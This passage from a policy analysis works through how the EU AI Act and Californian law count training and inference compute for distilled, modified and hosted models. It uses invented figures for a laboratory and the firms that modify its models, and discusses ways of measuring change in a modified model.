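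The argument for counting shared compute in full applies much better to copied weights than to a student model, which has only what it learned from a sample of the teacher's outputs. The example therefore refutes the rule as a measure of capability. Regulators may still have reason to consider the teacher's compute, because distillation can give a student abilities that its own compute would not predict.

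Taking the larger figure instead of the sum would remove the reversal. Erben and colleagues suggest this for models assembled from existing weights, which would by default take the highest compute total of any component, but they do not apply it to distillation. If regulators did, the student would have a total of 9.6 × 10^24, the same as its teacher. This total would still overstate the ability of a very small student, so the rule would also need a minimum for the student's own training, as New York's original clause had.

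Leaving teachers out of the count also creates a potential loophole. A developer could train a teacher above 10^25 FLOP, keep it in-house and sell only the students, each totalling about 10^24 FLOP. It is unclear whether the AI Act would cover the teacher. Recital 97, which the European Commission quotes in its draft, exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. A model that generates a product's training data could well be essential to that product. The recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but under the Act those duties generally apply to models that a provider places on the market.

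Regulating the hidden teacher directly would be better than adding its compute to every student, because the teacher is the more capable model. Regulators would still need a way to find unusually capable students. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and Erben and colleagues recommend investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, as a successfully distilled student is likely to do.

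### One dataset for ten students

Suppose the laboratory trained ten students of the same size on the same private dataset. The EU guidelines give no formula for dividing the generation compute among the students. The guidelines' reason for counting discarded samples applies to each student separately, because the laboratory needed the whole computation to produce the data that student learned from. Each student's total would therefore be 1.12 × 10^24 FLOP, however many others used the dataset.

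| Rule for the dataset | Each student | Sum for ten students | Operations performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation excluded | 0.72 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Generation divided equally | 0.76 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Generation counted in full | 1.12 | 11.2 | 7.6 |
| Generation and teacher counted in full | 10.72 | 107.2 | 17.2 |

All figures are in 10^24 FLOP, and the last column includes only the kinds of compute that the rule recognises. Counting generation in full for each student overstates the ten students' combined compute by 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the teacher's training compute to each total increases the error to 90 × 10^24 FLOP, mostly because it counts that training ten times.

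Erben and colleagues treat reuse as a reason to exclude all compute used to generate a dataset, and compare generation to creating an ordinary dataset. Two identical student models trained on the same text would be equally capable, whether people or a model wrote it. This is a strong argument if the purpose of the count is to compare finished models. But a developer can improve a dataset by using more compute, for example by generating ten solutions to each problem and keeping the best. If generation never counted, developers could move a growing share of their compute outside the total. This objection still applies when a dataset is reused, because every student model benefits from the better data.

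The discard rule is harder to apply when students use different parts of a dataset. Suppose the first student trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, the second trained on another 0.3 trillion, and the laboratory deleted the remaining 0.4 trillion for poor quality. The first student's count should include the operations used to generate its own tokens (0.12 × 10^24) and the deleted ones (0.16 × 10^24). It can reasonably leave out the second student's tokens, which were neither used for the first student nor discarded. The first student's total would then be 1.0 × 10^24 operations. The guidelines do not cover this case.

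### Publishing a private dataset

The EU exemption applies to synthetic data that "is publicly accessible", but the guidelines do not specify when the data must be accessible. If the laboratory trained the student on private data and published the dataset a month later, a literal reading might reduce the student's total from 1.12 to 0.72 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the student had not changed.

The reduction doesn't change the student's status, but it could matter for a larger model. Suppose the reasoning model generated 4 trillion tokens for the assistant's further training, which can use only 0.5 trillion of them. Generating the tokens would take 1.6 × 10^24 operations and bring the assistant's total to 10.6 × 10^24. Publishing all 4 trillion could reduce the total to 9.0 × 10^24, below the threshold.

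The result would be less clear if the laboratory published only the 0.5 trillion tokens it had selected. Generating those tokens took 0.2 × 10^24 operations, and generating the rejected ones took 1.4 × 10^24. The rejected tokens would still be private, so their compute arguably counts, which would make the total 10.4 × 10^24. The laboratory could reply that the exemption covers all the compute needed to create the published selection, including the rejected samples. The guidelines use the same reasoning to count the compute for rejected samples when the data is private.

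The European Commission exempts the compute used to generate public synthetic data because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That reason applies to people who download the data, but not to the laboratory that generated it. The laboratory should therefore keep the generation compute in its own total after publication, while later users can leave it out.

This reading also covers a dataset that the laboratory uploads the day before training starts, which the literal wording would seem to exempt. Casper and colleagues' exception for a developer's own recent releases would cover it too, but a six-month limit would allow a developer to publish a dataset, wait and then train on it without counting the compute used to generate it. A rule based on who generated the data would have no such time limit, but developers would have to keep generation records for as long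 as they use the data.

A developer that published a dataset to lower its compute count would also let competitors train on it. That makes publishing less attractive for the best data, but a developer could still publish an older dataset that no longer gives it much of an advantage.

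## When another firm modifies a model

A compute total shows whether a model crosses a threshold, but not which company has the resulting obligations. A laboratory that keeps developing its own model remains the provider of every version, but if another firm trains the model further, regulators have to decide whether that firm becomes a provider too. In the invented case, the other firm uses 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP to retrain one of the laboratory's models. Its obligations under the AI Act depend on which model it started from and what it can find out about the laboratory's compute.

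### The one-third rule

Developers can modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models" (AI Act, Recital 97), but the Act has no test for when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission adapts a test from EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. Under the Commission's version, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

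Compute serves as the indicator of a significant change. A modifier normally becomes the provider if:

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

The European Commission's April 2025 draft instead applied the same fixed limits to modifiers as to a provider's own new versions. The final rule is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more operations, so modifiers of larger models would reach a fixed limit with less data.

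For a dense model, the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D turns this into a rule about data. If the original model trained on D tokens and the modifier trains all P parameters on d more, the ratio is:

(6 × P × d) / (6 × P × D) = d / D

The number of parameters cancels out, so the modifier becomes the provider once it has trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. The laboratory trained its base model on 7 trillion tokens, so the limit is 2.33 trillion. If the other firm used its 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for ordinary training of the base model, it trained on 2.5 trillion tokens.

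The rule treats models equally whatever their number of parameters, as the European Commission wants, but it sets different limits for models trained on different amounts of data. The laboratory's student model has only 8 billion parameters but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier could train it on another 5 trillion before becoming its provider. That is more than twice the allowance for the base model, and the guidelines give no reason for the difference.

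Few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. The European Commission says in an FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, but it expects more of them to become providers as firms use more compute for modifications.

### What a new provider has to do

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it used for the modification. A firm outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The laboratory remains the provider of the original model.

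The duties on systemic risk are much heavier. If the original model carries systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier, as the new provider, must notify the Commission. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks. A sentence in the Commission's draft guidelines would have required the modifier to assess the modified model's risks afresh, using whatever information about the original was available. The final guidelines omit that sentence but apply the full set of risk duties to the modifier.

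A new provider can also acquire these duties if its version crosses 10^25, because the compute used to produce the weights it reuses counts towards the total. If the other firm started from the base model, it would have to notify the Commission, because its version would total 11.4 × 10^24, although the base model alone was below the threshold.

It can be unclear who modified a model. Some firms fine-tune a model through an online service run by its original developer and never receive the weights. The European Commission decides such cases individually and says control over the weights may be an important factor. A developer that kept the weights might therefore count as the modifier. If a customer used the service to train the base model with another 2.0 × 10^24 operations, the developer could become responsible for a version trained with a total of 10.4 × 10^24 operations.

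### The limit for the other firm

The same 3.0 × 10^24 operations can be above or below the limit, depending on the starting point. The table gives each limit in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Original model | A third of its compute | The firm's 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (8.4) | 2.8 | Over |
| Reasoning model, rollouts counted (9.6) | 3.2 | Under |
| Reasoning model, rollouts left out (8.8) | 2.93 | Over |
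| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 0.033 | Over |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.33 | Under |

The reasoning model appears twice because the guidelines use cumulative training compute only for models with systemic risk. On its own path the model is below 10^25, so the guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates".

Whether rollouts contribute directly is debatable, because they don't change any weights themselves but the update depends on them. If they count, as Erben and colleagues' proposed test implies, the limit is 3.2 × 10^24 and the other firm is not a provider.

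The firm's version of the reasoning model has a total of 12.6 × 10^24, well above the threshold for systemic risk. If rollouts are left out of the count, the firm is a provider and has to notify the Commission. If they are included, the firm is not a provider and does not have to notify, and the laboratory has no duty to assess a version that someone else made. The Commission could remove the problem by using cumulative compute for both classes whenever it applies the one-third rule, or by stating that rollouts contribute directly.

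The firm also needs to know the laboratory's compute. Under the Act, providers must give the authorities information about the computational resources they used. The European Commission's FAQ lists the architecture and parameters among the information they must give to companies that build on their models, but not the computational resources. A firm that knows the number of parameters and can find out the number of training tokens can estimate the compute. With the 30 per cent margin allowed for estimates, the limit for the base model could be anywhere from 1.96 to 3.64 × 10^24, so the firm could not tell whether its 3.0 × 10^24 was over the limit.

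If the firm can neither learn the figure nor estimate it, the European Commission sets the limit at a third of the 10^25 threshold for an original model with systemic risk, and a third of the 10^23 threshold for any other general-purpose model. These fallback limits are almost always stricter than the real ones, because a model usually enters each class by exceeding its threshold. The exceptions are models that the Commission places in a class despite their lower compute.

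For a large model just below 10^25 operations, the true limit is 84 times as high as the fallback. A firm that did not know the base model's compute would become a provider after adding only 0.1 × 10^24 operations, about 1 per cent of the original training compute. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask for the figure, and a laboratory can impose duties on its customers by refusing to disclose it.

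### A model above the threshold without a provider

Suppose another company, Alder, trains the base model further with 2.0 × 10^24 operations and sells the result. The total for Alder's version is 10.4 × 10^24, which is over the European threshold. But Alder added less than a third of the base model's compute, so it is not a provider under the one-third rule. The laboratory is not the provider of Alder's version either, because it neither made nor commissioned it. The Act requires "the provider" to notify the Commission, so on the most natural reading of the guidelines, nobody has to notify it about Alder's version.

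If the laboratory had done the same training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. The two models could be identical.

The European Commission's draft guidelines covered this case. A modifier would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if the original compute and the modification together exceeded 10^25, and if it knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. The Commission's reason was that the original provider would not have assessed any systemic risk, because its own model was below the threshold. The Commission left this rule out of the final guidelines without giving a reason. Since it had already considered the case, the omission may be deliberate.

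The Commission could still argue that Alder is a provider. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A modification that takes a model over the threshold for systemic risk could meet that test. Alder could reply that it relied on the published figure and that a model trained with 10.4 × 10^24 operations may differ little from one trained with 9.9 × 10^24. Designating the model as one with systemic risk would not settle whether Alder is a provider, because the resulting duties also fall on a provider.

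*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces this kind of uncertainty to the Act's definitions. Under Article 25, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system becomes a provider. For general-purpose models, the paper has to work this out from a recital about modification and the general definition of a provider. It cites Holtman and Chin (2025) on the resulting ambiguity about whether some modified models are unregulated.

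With a single modification, the gap is fairly narrow. An increase of no more than a third can take a model over 10^25 operations only if the original used at least 7.5 × 10^24, and the result cannot exceed about 13.3 × 10^24. Restoring the draft's rule would close the gap, but it would also cover trivial changes. A firm that added 0.5 × 10^24 operations to the reasoning model would bring the total to 10.1 × 10^24 and have to assess the whole model, although it had added only 5 per cent. The Commission could avoid this by combining the draft's rule with a minimum size for the modification.

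### Several modifiers in turn

The gap widens when firms build on each other's versions. Suppose a company called Birch trains Alder's model with another 3.0 × 10^24 operations. The limit is now a third of 10.4 × 10^24, or 3.47 × 10^24, so Birch is below it as well. Birch's version has taken a total of 13.4 × 10^24 operations to train, and still nobody has assessed its systemic risk. The same amount of training on the laboratory's base model would have exceeded the limit of 2.8 × 10^24 and made Birch a provider.

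This result assumes that Alder's version is the "original model" for Birch. The guidelines do not mention chains of modifiers, so the Commission could instead compare Birch's work with the laboratory's base model, which would make Birch a provider.

If each version counts as the next firm's original, the limit keeps rising. Each firm can increase the total by up to a third, so after n modifications the compute can reach:

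original compute × (4/3)^n

Three firms modifying a model in turn could raise its total compute from 8.4 × 10^24 to 19.9 × 10^24 FLOP without any of them becoming a provider. A single firm might try the same thing by releasing its work in stages and treating each release as a new original model. Regulators could reasonably reject that, since the firm would be splitting one modification into parts.

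For separate firms, a better rule would add up all the modifications since the last version whose provider took on the Act's duties. Alder and Birch together added 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP to the base model, well above a third of the compute used to train it, so Birch would become the provider when it released its version. Birch would need to know how much training Alder had done, but Alder currently has no duty to document it because it isn't a provider. A short statement of the added compute with every modified model would be enough.

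### Joint development and work for others

The result changes again if the companies planned the work together. The European Commission distinguishes independent modifiers from those who act on the original provider's behalf. If the laboratory hired Alder to train the base model further, the compute Alder used would count toward the laboratory's model, and the laboratory would have to notify the Commission once the total passed 10^25 floating-point operations.

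If a company has a model developed on its behalf and places it on the market, that company is the provider, even if its contractor performed every operation. If individuals or organisations develop a model for a consortium that places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, which the Commission decides case by case. Uploading a model to another company's repository does not make the repository's owner a provider.

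A company can become a model's provider without training the model. If a laboratory outside the EU clearly excludes its model from use on the EU market, but another company builds the unmodified model into a product and sells it there, the Commission would treat the seller as the model's provider. Provider status in the EU therefore depends mainly on putting a model on the market. The one-third rule is an exception because it makes provider status depend on compute.

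Casper and colleagues instead start from the developer, and would count all the compute that formal partners use on the model. The table shows the results of both approaches for Alder's version of the base model.

| Arrangement between the laboratory and Alder | Provider under the EU guidelines | Compute that Casper and colleagues would count, in 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Alder works on the laboratory's behalf | Laboratory | 10.4 |
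| They develop the model as a formal consortium | Usually the coordinator | 10.4 |
| Alder buys the weights and works independently | Probably nobody | Presumably 10.4 |
| Alder downloads free, open weights and works independently | Probably nobody | 2.0 |

The approaches differ most clearly when Alder buys the weights. Casper and colleagues count the compute behind purchased weights, so Alder could not avoid a threshold by paying another company to do most of the training. Under the EU rule, the inherited compute is part of the model's total whether or not Alder paid for the weights, but Alder is not covered because its own contribution is too small.

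Neither approach deals fully with loose collaborations. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed standards would have to address crowdsourced and federated development, in which many participants each do part of the training. If hundreds of volunteers contribute chips to one training run, each may use little compute, and they may have no formal agreement. The Commission's approach at least identifies a coordinator, if the project has one.

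### Fixed limits in California

California's SB 53, which is in force, has no equivalent of the one-third rule in its definition of a frontier model. The definition counts compute used for material modifications by "the developer", but does not specify whether a company that modifies another company's model must also count the original training run.

Suppose both amounts of compute were ten times as large. The base model would have used 0.84 × 10^26 operations, and the other firm would have added 0.3 × 10^26. Counting both gives 1.14 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold of 10^26, while the firm's own work is far below it. The firm's duties more plausibly depend on its own compute alone. Otherwise, anyone who made a material change to a model above 10^26 operations would become a frontier developer, however little compute the change took.

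An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, dealt with modifiers directly. As *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* explains, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Under a secondary threshold, it would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

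The cost condition would have made little difference at recent prices. At the H100 speed and prices assumed for the student model, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $25 million to $51 million.

The bill called a model with smaller modifications a "covered model derivative". This category also included unmodified copies, copies with post-training changes unrelated to fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. The EU guidelines have no equivalent term for modified models that are too close to the original to count as new.

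SB 1047's fixed limit was 30 per cent of its main compute threshold, so it would have resembled the EU rule for models just above 10^26 operations. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, SB 1047 would have covered a modification that used 3 per cent of the original compute, while the EU rule would require more than 33 per cent. Casper and colleagues see the appeal of a secondary threshold, because modest further development can substantially change a highly capable model. But SB 1047's version applied only if the original model was covered. In the enlarged example, the base model is below 10^26, so the other firm would not have met the secondary threshold even though it used 3 × 10^25 operations.

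### How little compute can change a model

The European Commission expects a modification to change a model significantly if it uses more than a third of the original model's compute, but it cites no experiment for that figure. The available evidence suggests that smaller modifications can matter too. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* found a small gain from fine-tuning and, on that basis, recommends counting fine-tuning towards a threshold when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute. The paper addressed this advice to the United States, where an executive order, since revoked, had set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Alder's modification used compute equal to 24 per cent of the base model's, so it would count under that proposal.

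How much fine-tuning changes a model's performance depends on the task. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* compares the fine-tuned model families Bloomz, Flan and Minerva with their base models. Developers trained Bloomz and Flan to follow instructions, and Google trained Minerva further on mathematics. In every case the fine-tuning took less than 10 per cent of the original compute, yet it could have a significant effect, particularly on narrow tasks. According to the paper, researchers generally think that most fine-tuning adjusts a model's general capabilities without greatly increasing them. The one-third rule therefore makes more sense as a test of general ability than of one dangerous skill.

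Compute is an even poorer guide to changes in safety. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that modifying a model can increase risk either by improving the model or by removing its safeguards. For example, a laboratory might train a model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, and another developer might undo that training. They cite research on cheaply removing safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B. Such a modification could leave the model's abilities largely unchanged and use far less compute than any plausible limit.

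Lowering the limit enough to catch these changes would also cover a vast number of harmless modifiers. Williams and colleagues expect regulators will have to require the original developers to reduce the risks of modification, for instance by restricting which changes customers can make. They would add duties for downstream developers only where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. But the original developer cannot predict every modification, and it has much less control once it publishes the weights. A modifier knows what it changed but may lack the information about the original model needed to assess the result.

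### Measuring the change in behaviour

Regulators could also test how much a model has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) set out methods for this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The study does not represent the Commission's position and leaves the choice of any limit to policymakers.

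Their preferred method compares capability profiles. A tester estimates the level of the original and modified models in four cognitive domains, then adds up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

distance = Σ |original level − modified level|

Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this measure partly because the distances from successive modifications add up, as long as later modifiers do not reverse earlier changes. Suppose Alder raises the base model's score in one domain by 6 points, and Birch then raises that score by another 5 points and the score in a second domain by 4. Alder's change is 6, Birch's is 9, and the distance from the base model to Birch's version is 15. If the limit were 10, neither change would cross it alone, but Birch's version would count as a new model when compared with the laboratory's base model.

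This formula counts a loss of ability the same as a gain. A firm could therefore become the provider of a new model by making an existing one less capable, for example if removing its knowledge of dangerous chemistry also weakened its general science. For duties on systemic risk, regulators would do better to count only gains.

The other direct method compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement:

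CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models choose the same answer. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach by chance. If both models answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly, they would both be right 64 per cent of the time by chance and would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3 per cent of the time, so expected agreement is 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree 90 per cent of the time, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

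The two methods can give opposite results. A modified model might make different mistakes from the original while scoring the same overall, which would lower CAPA but leave the capability profile unchanged. Or it might give the same answers to all but the hardest questions and do much better on those, which would change the profile more than CAPA. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their range of abilities, and because CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions. CAPA could still help detect a change in one sensitive field.

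Capability profiles would not identify a firm that only removed a model's refusals, since the model could do the same things as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave the details to future work.

Testing also takes more effort than counting operations, and a firm can only test a modified model once it exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore consider proxies, such as the amount of compute or data used in a modification, and call for experiments on which ones predict changes in behaviour. They know of no reliable way to set an upper bound on how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and doubt that one will appear soon. A modifier below the one-third limit therefore cannot infer from its compute alone that the model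 has barely changed.

For most modifications, compute is still the more practical starting point, because a firm can estimate it before training begins. Behavioural tests would be most useful in cases such as Alder's and Birch's, where total compute exceeds 10^25 but the last modifier's compute is below the one-third threshold. The Commission could require the modifier to compare its version with the last one that a provider had assessed, or with the original if nobody had assessed any. It could hold the modifier responsible if the comparison showed a significant gain in ability or a loss of safeguards.

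## Inference on servers shared by many customers

A firm can also build on the laboratory's model without changing it, by sending requests to the laboratory's servers. The firm never receives the weights, and its requests run on the same chips as those of other customers. The operations used to answer these requests take place after training, so they normally fall outside every threshold described so far. But developers use some of the resulting text for further training, and some researchers want the law to cover inference itself. In both cases, someone has to decide which operations belong to which model or customer.

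### How a server answers several customers at once

Suppose the laboratory hosts its reasoning model, which has 200 billion parameters. For each request, the server first processes all the prompt's tokens together, a stage called prefill. It stores intermediate results, known as keys and values, that the model needs to relate later tokens to earlier ones. The server then generates the answer one token at a time, a stage called decoding. Each token in either stage takes about two operations per parameter, or 4 × 10^11 FLOP.

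If a server decoded for one customer at a time, its chips would spend most of their time reading weights from memory. Each new token requires reading all the weights, or 400 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the arithmetic is quick by comparison. The operator therefore groups requests into a batch, so that the chips read the weights once and use them to produce one token for each request. This saves time and energy but doesn't reduce the number of operations. A batch of 64 requests takes 64 × 4 × 10^11 operations for these tokens, the same as 64 separate passes. Each customer's operations remain distinct, so a rule for dividing a batch among customers is needed only when counting energy or chip-hours rather than FLOP.

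Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions or a long contract. With prompt caching, the server saves operations by keeping the keys and values for that text and reusing them when another request begins identically. Any change near the start forces the server to recompute everything after the change. OpenAI sets a minimum length of 1,024 tokens for its recent models and keeps cached text eligible for the cheaper rate for at least 30 minutes. According to *Prompt caching*, Anthropic's guide for Claude users, caching does not affect the answer.

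Draft models speed up decoding but often add operations. The laboratory could use its 8-billion-parameter student to propose the next four tokens and have the large model check them in a single pass. The large model keeps the proposals that come before the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own. If it accepts three, the pass yields four tokens, but the large model has processed five, namely the latest token of the existing text and the four proposals. Including the student's work, the pass takes about 2.06 × 10^12 FLOP, compared with 1.6 × 10^12 for generating four tokens without a draft model. The answer still arrives sooner because the large model makes one pass instead of four.

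A count based on the length of the answer would miss this extra work. Ansari (2026) considered including draft-model accounting in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern inference, but dropped it because none of the four vendors studied offered it and at most one academic source discussed it.

Operators also keep spare machines switched on to handle sudden traffic and breakdowns. These machines use electricity and cost money, but they perform no model operations until a request arrives.

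### Four customers and one cached prompt

Suppose four customers send the reasoning model the same 9,000-token prompt, each followed by 1,000 tokens of its own. The server processes the shared prompt once and reuses it. Ignoring attention costs, which grow with the length of the text, the total is:

(9,000 + 4 × 1,000) × 4 × 10^11 = 5.2 × 10^15 FLOP

The operator can assign shared inference compute to customers in at least three ways. It can divide the total equally, count each request as if it had run alone, or count for each customer only the operations its request added once the prompt was in the cache.

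| Method | Each customer, in 10^15 FLOP | Sum for all four | Compared with the 5.2 performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 1.3 | 5.2 | Equal |
| As if alone | 4.0 | 16.0 | 10.8 too high |
| Marginal cost | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.6 unassigned |

The unassigned 3.6 × 10^15 FLOP went to processing the shared prompt. The operator could assign it to the first customer, but that customer's total would then be ten times each other customer's for the same service.

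Equal sharing works here because the four requests are the same length. If one customer added 4,000 tokens instead of 1,000, an equal split of the new total would assign each customer 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP, even though the other three requests had not changed. A better method assigns each customer the compute for its own tokens and divides only the compute for the shared prompt. Three customers would then have 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP each, and the fourth would have 2.5 × 10^15.

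Even with this method, a customer's figure depends on how many others share the prompt. A fifth customer would reduce each share of the prompt from 0.9 × 10^15 to 0.72 × 10^15 FLOP. That is acceptable in an energy account, where the shares should add up to the server's total computation. For a limit on the computation used for one answer, it is better to count each request as if it were processed alone, because the answer draws on all 10,000 tokens and would be the same without the cache.

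Bills are a poor substitute for any of these figures. At OpenAI's usual rates for recent models, writing a prompt to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it costs a tenth of the normal price. If all the tokens in the example were input, the first customer would pay the equivalent of 12,250 tokens at the normal price, and each of the others would pay for 1,900. The total of 17,950 is well above the 13,000 tokens the server processed. OpenAI also notes that a request can qualify for the lower price even if the machine does not reuse the stored results.

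### Whether customers share caches in practice

Providers now generally keep the caches of different organisations separate, but some did not in 2024. For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October of that year. They sent a prompt from one account, then timed the response to a prompt with the same beginning from another. Responses that were consistently faster than those to random prompts indicated a shared cache. The tests detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the cache between customers.

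Such sharing lets an attacker guess a text, send it, and learn from the response time whether somebody else recently sent the same text. Gu and colleagues informed the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes, including ending the sharing between organisations.

OpenAI says it does not share prompt caches between organisations, and Microsoft says it does not share them between subscriptions to its Azure cloud service. Google Cloud says it confines each cache for Claude models to a single customer project. Anthropic says it never shares caches between organisations, and that since 5 February 2026 it has also kept the caches of workspaces within an organisation separate on its own service. The 2024 audit is better evidence of what servers do than these statements, but it is now old.

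Gateways such as OpenRouter, which forward requests from many users to the providers that run the models, may weaken this separation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) investigates whether OpenRouter's use of shared credentials causes providers to treat all its users as one organisation and pool their caches.

If the four customers in the example were separate organisations with separate caches, the server would process the prompt four times and perform 16 × 10^15 FLOP. Keeping the caches separate for privacy would therefore add 10.8 × 10^15 FLOP compared with sharing one. Every method would assign each customer 4 × 10^15 FLOP, because they would share no compute. The allocation problem mostly arises within one account, for example when a software company sends the same instructions on behalf of four clients. OpenAI lets such a company give each client a separate key, which keeps their cache records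 separate.

### Idle machines and Google's figure per prompt

A per-request figure can depend heavily on what the operator includes. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. A narrower method, closer to that of earlier studies, gives 0.10 watt-hours.

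| Component | Narrow method, Wh | Full method, Wh |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in use | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Processors and memory of the host machines | Left out | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | Left out | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other data centre overhead | Left out | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Idle machines account for only a seventh of the gap between the two totals. Without them, the full figure would fall from 0.24 to 0.22 watt-hours. The host machines and the choice of data centres each account for more. The narrow method uses only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, while the full method averages across all of them, and this difference alone adds 0.04 watt-hours to the energy for the AI chips.

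Elsworth and colleagues divide the energy used by each model's machines by the number of prompts the model answered. They rank the models by this average and report the figure for the model that served the median prompt. A one-line question and a long analysis sent to the same model therefore get the same figure, as they would under equal sharing. If half as many prompts shared the same idle reserve, the reserve's contribution would double to 0.04 watt-hours per prompt, although the prompts had not changed.

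The idle share would probably be larger for a small operator with irregular traffic than for Google, which can reduce idle time by moving models between machines as demand changes. If an operator reserves machines for one customer, it can reasonably assign all their idle energy to that customer. When the reserve protects all customers, there is no obvious one to assign the idle energy to.

Idle time should add nothing to a count of FLOP, but it can cause an error in the hardware-based estimate. If the chips were idle for half the day, an operator that applied the utilisation of the busy hours to the whole day would report twice the true number of operations.

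### When serving becomes part of training

Under current law, a model doesn't cross a compute threshold by serving many customers. The AI Act's cumulative count covers compute for work meant to improve a model before deployment, so it excludes ordinary serving. Ansari finds that the threshold rules in the AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary code don't address inference.

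Inference that generates private training data counts towards the European 10^25 test. Two identical requests on the same server may therefore affect a model's total differently, depending on how the developer later uses the answers.

Rollouts are the clearest case. The laboratory used 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP to generate about 2 trillion tokens of rollouts, in the same way as it generates answers to customers. The European Commission doesn't mention rollouts by name, but they are private data that the model generates for its own training, so all of them should count towards the 10^25 test, including those with low scores. California's SB 53 covers rollouts more directly because its definition mentions reinforcement learning.

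A developer might generate rollouts for training on its customer servers during quiet hours. An estimate from chip-hours would then include both training and serving, so the developer would need a record of which tokens each job processed. Caching also affects the count. If the model makes 16 attempts at a 2,000-token problem and writes 8,000 tokens each time, the server processes 130,000 tokens if it caches the problem and 160,000 if it doesn't. If the server used the cache, training compute should be based on the lower figure, because the server processed the problem only once. The developer doesn't need to allocate this compute among models, since all the attempts train the same one.

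Conversations with customers are harder to classify. Suppose the assistant, which also has 200 billion parameters, processes 5 trillion tokens for customers, and the laboratory later trains an updated version on 1 per cent of those tokens. Processing all the tokens takes 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, including 0.02 × 10^24 for the 1 per cent later used in training. Training on that 1 per cent takes another 0.06 × 10^24 FLOP.

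| What counts | Updated assistant, in 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Previous total and new training only | 9.06 |
| Also serving the selected conversations | 9.08 |
| Also serving all the other customers | 11.06 |

The Commission's general rule points to the second figure, because it includes compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, whatever the original motive. The laboratory could argue for the first figure, since it did not serve the selected customers to improve a model. The guidelines' rule on discarded samples does not require the last figure, which is above the European threshold, because that rule concerns samples that a developer generated in order to choose among them. The laboratory answered these customers because they asked, and would have done so if it had never trained on the results.

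The laboratory should count extra compute that it used to collect training data. If it generated two answers to every question and asked customers which they preferred, the second answers would exist largely for training, so all the compute used to generate them should count. Text that customers write themselves takes no compute to generate.

### Calls to other models during development

A developer can also send requests to a hosted model while building another, for example to grade answers, rewrite documents or write the training software. The developer is then a customer on a shared server, possibly a competitor's.

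Caching can cut the compute used for grading by a factor of ten. Suppose the laboratory sends a million answers of 1,000 tokens each to a 200-billion-parameter grader, always with the same 9,000-token instructions. If the instructions stay in the cache throughout, the grader processes about a billion tokens and uses 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Counting every call as if it had run alone gives 4 × 10^21 FLOP. An outside developer knows how many tokens it sent, but needs the host's record of cache use to choose between the two figures.

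Either amount is tiny compared with the laboratory's 10^24-scale training runs. The counting method could still matter in reinforcement learning, where a grader may run for as long as the model being trained. Since the guidelines count compute that contributed to the model, the operations the grader performed are the better figure.

The EU guidelines' exemption for lessons learnt by humans may not cover software written by a model, because humans may learn nothing when a coding model designs a better training program. Read literally, the Commission's general rule could therefore include the compute the coding model used. That would be strange, because the same program written by an engineer would add nothing to the total. It would be more sensible to exclude help with software and count the compute used to generate outputs that the developer trains on or uses to score training examples. The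 exemption's reference to humans will become harder to apply as automated research becomes more common.

### The argument for a threshold on inference

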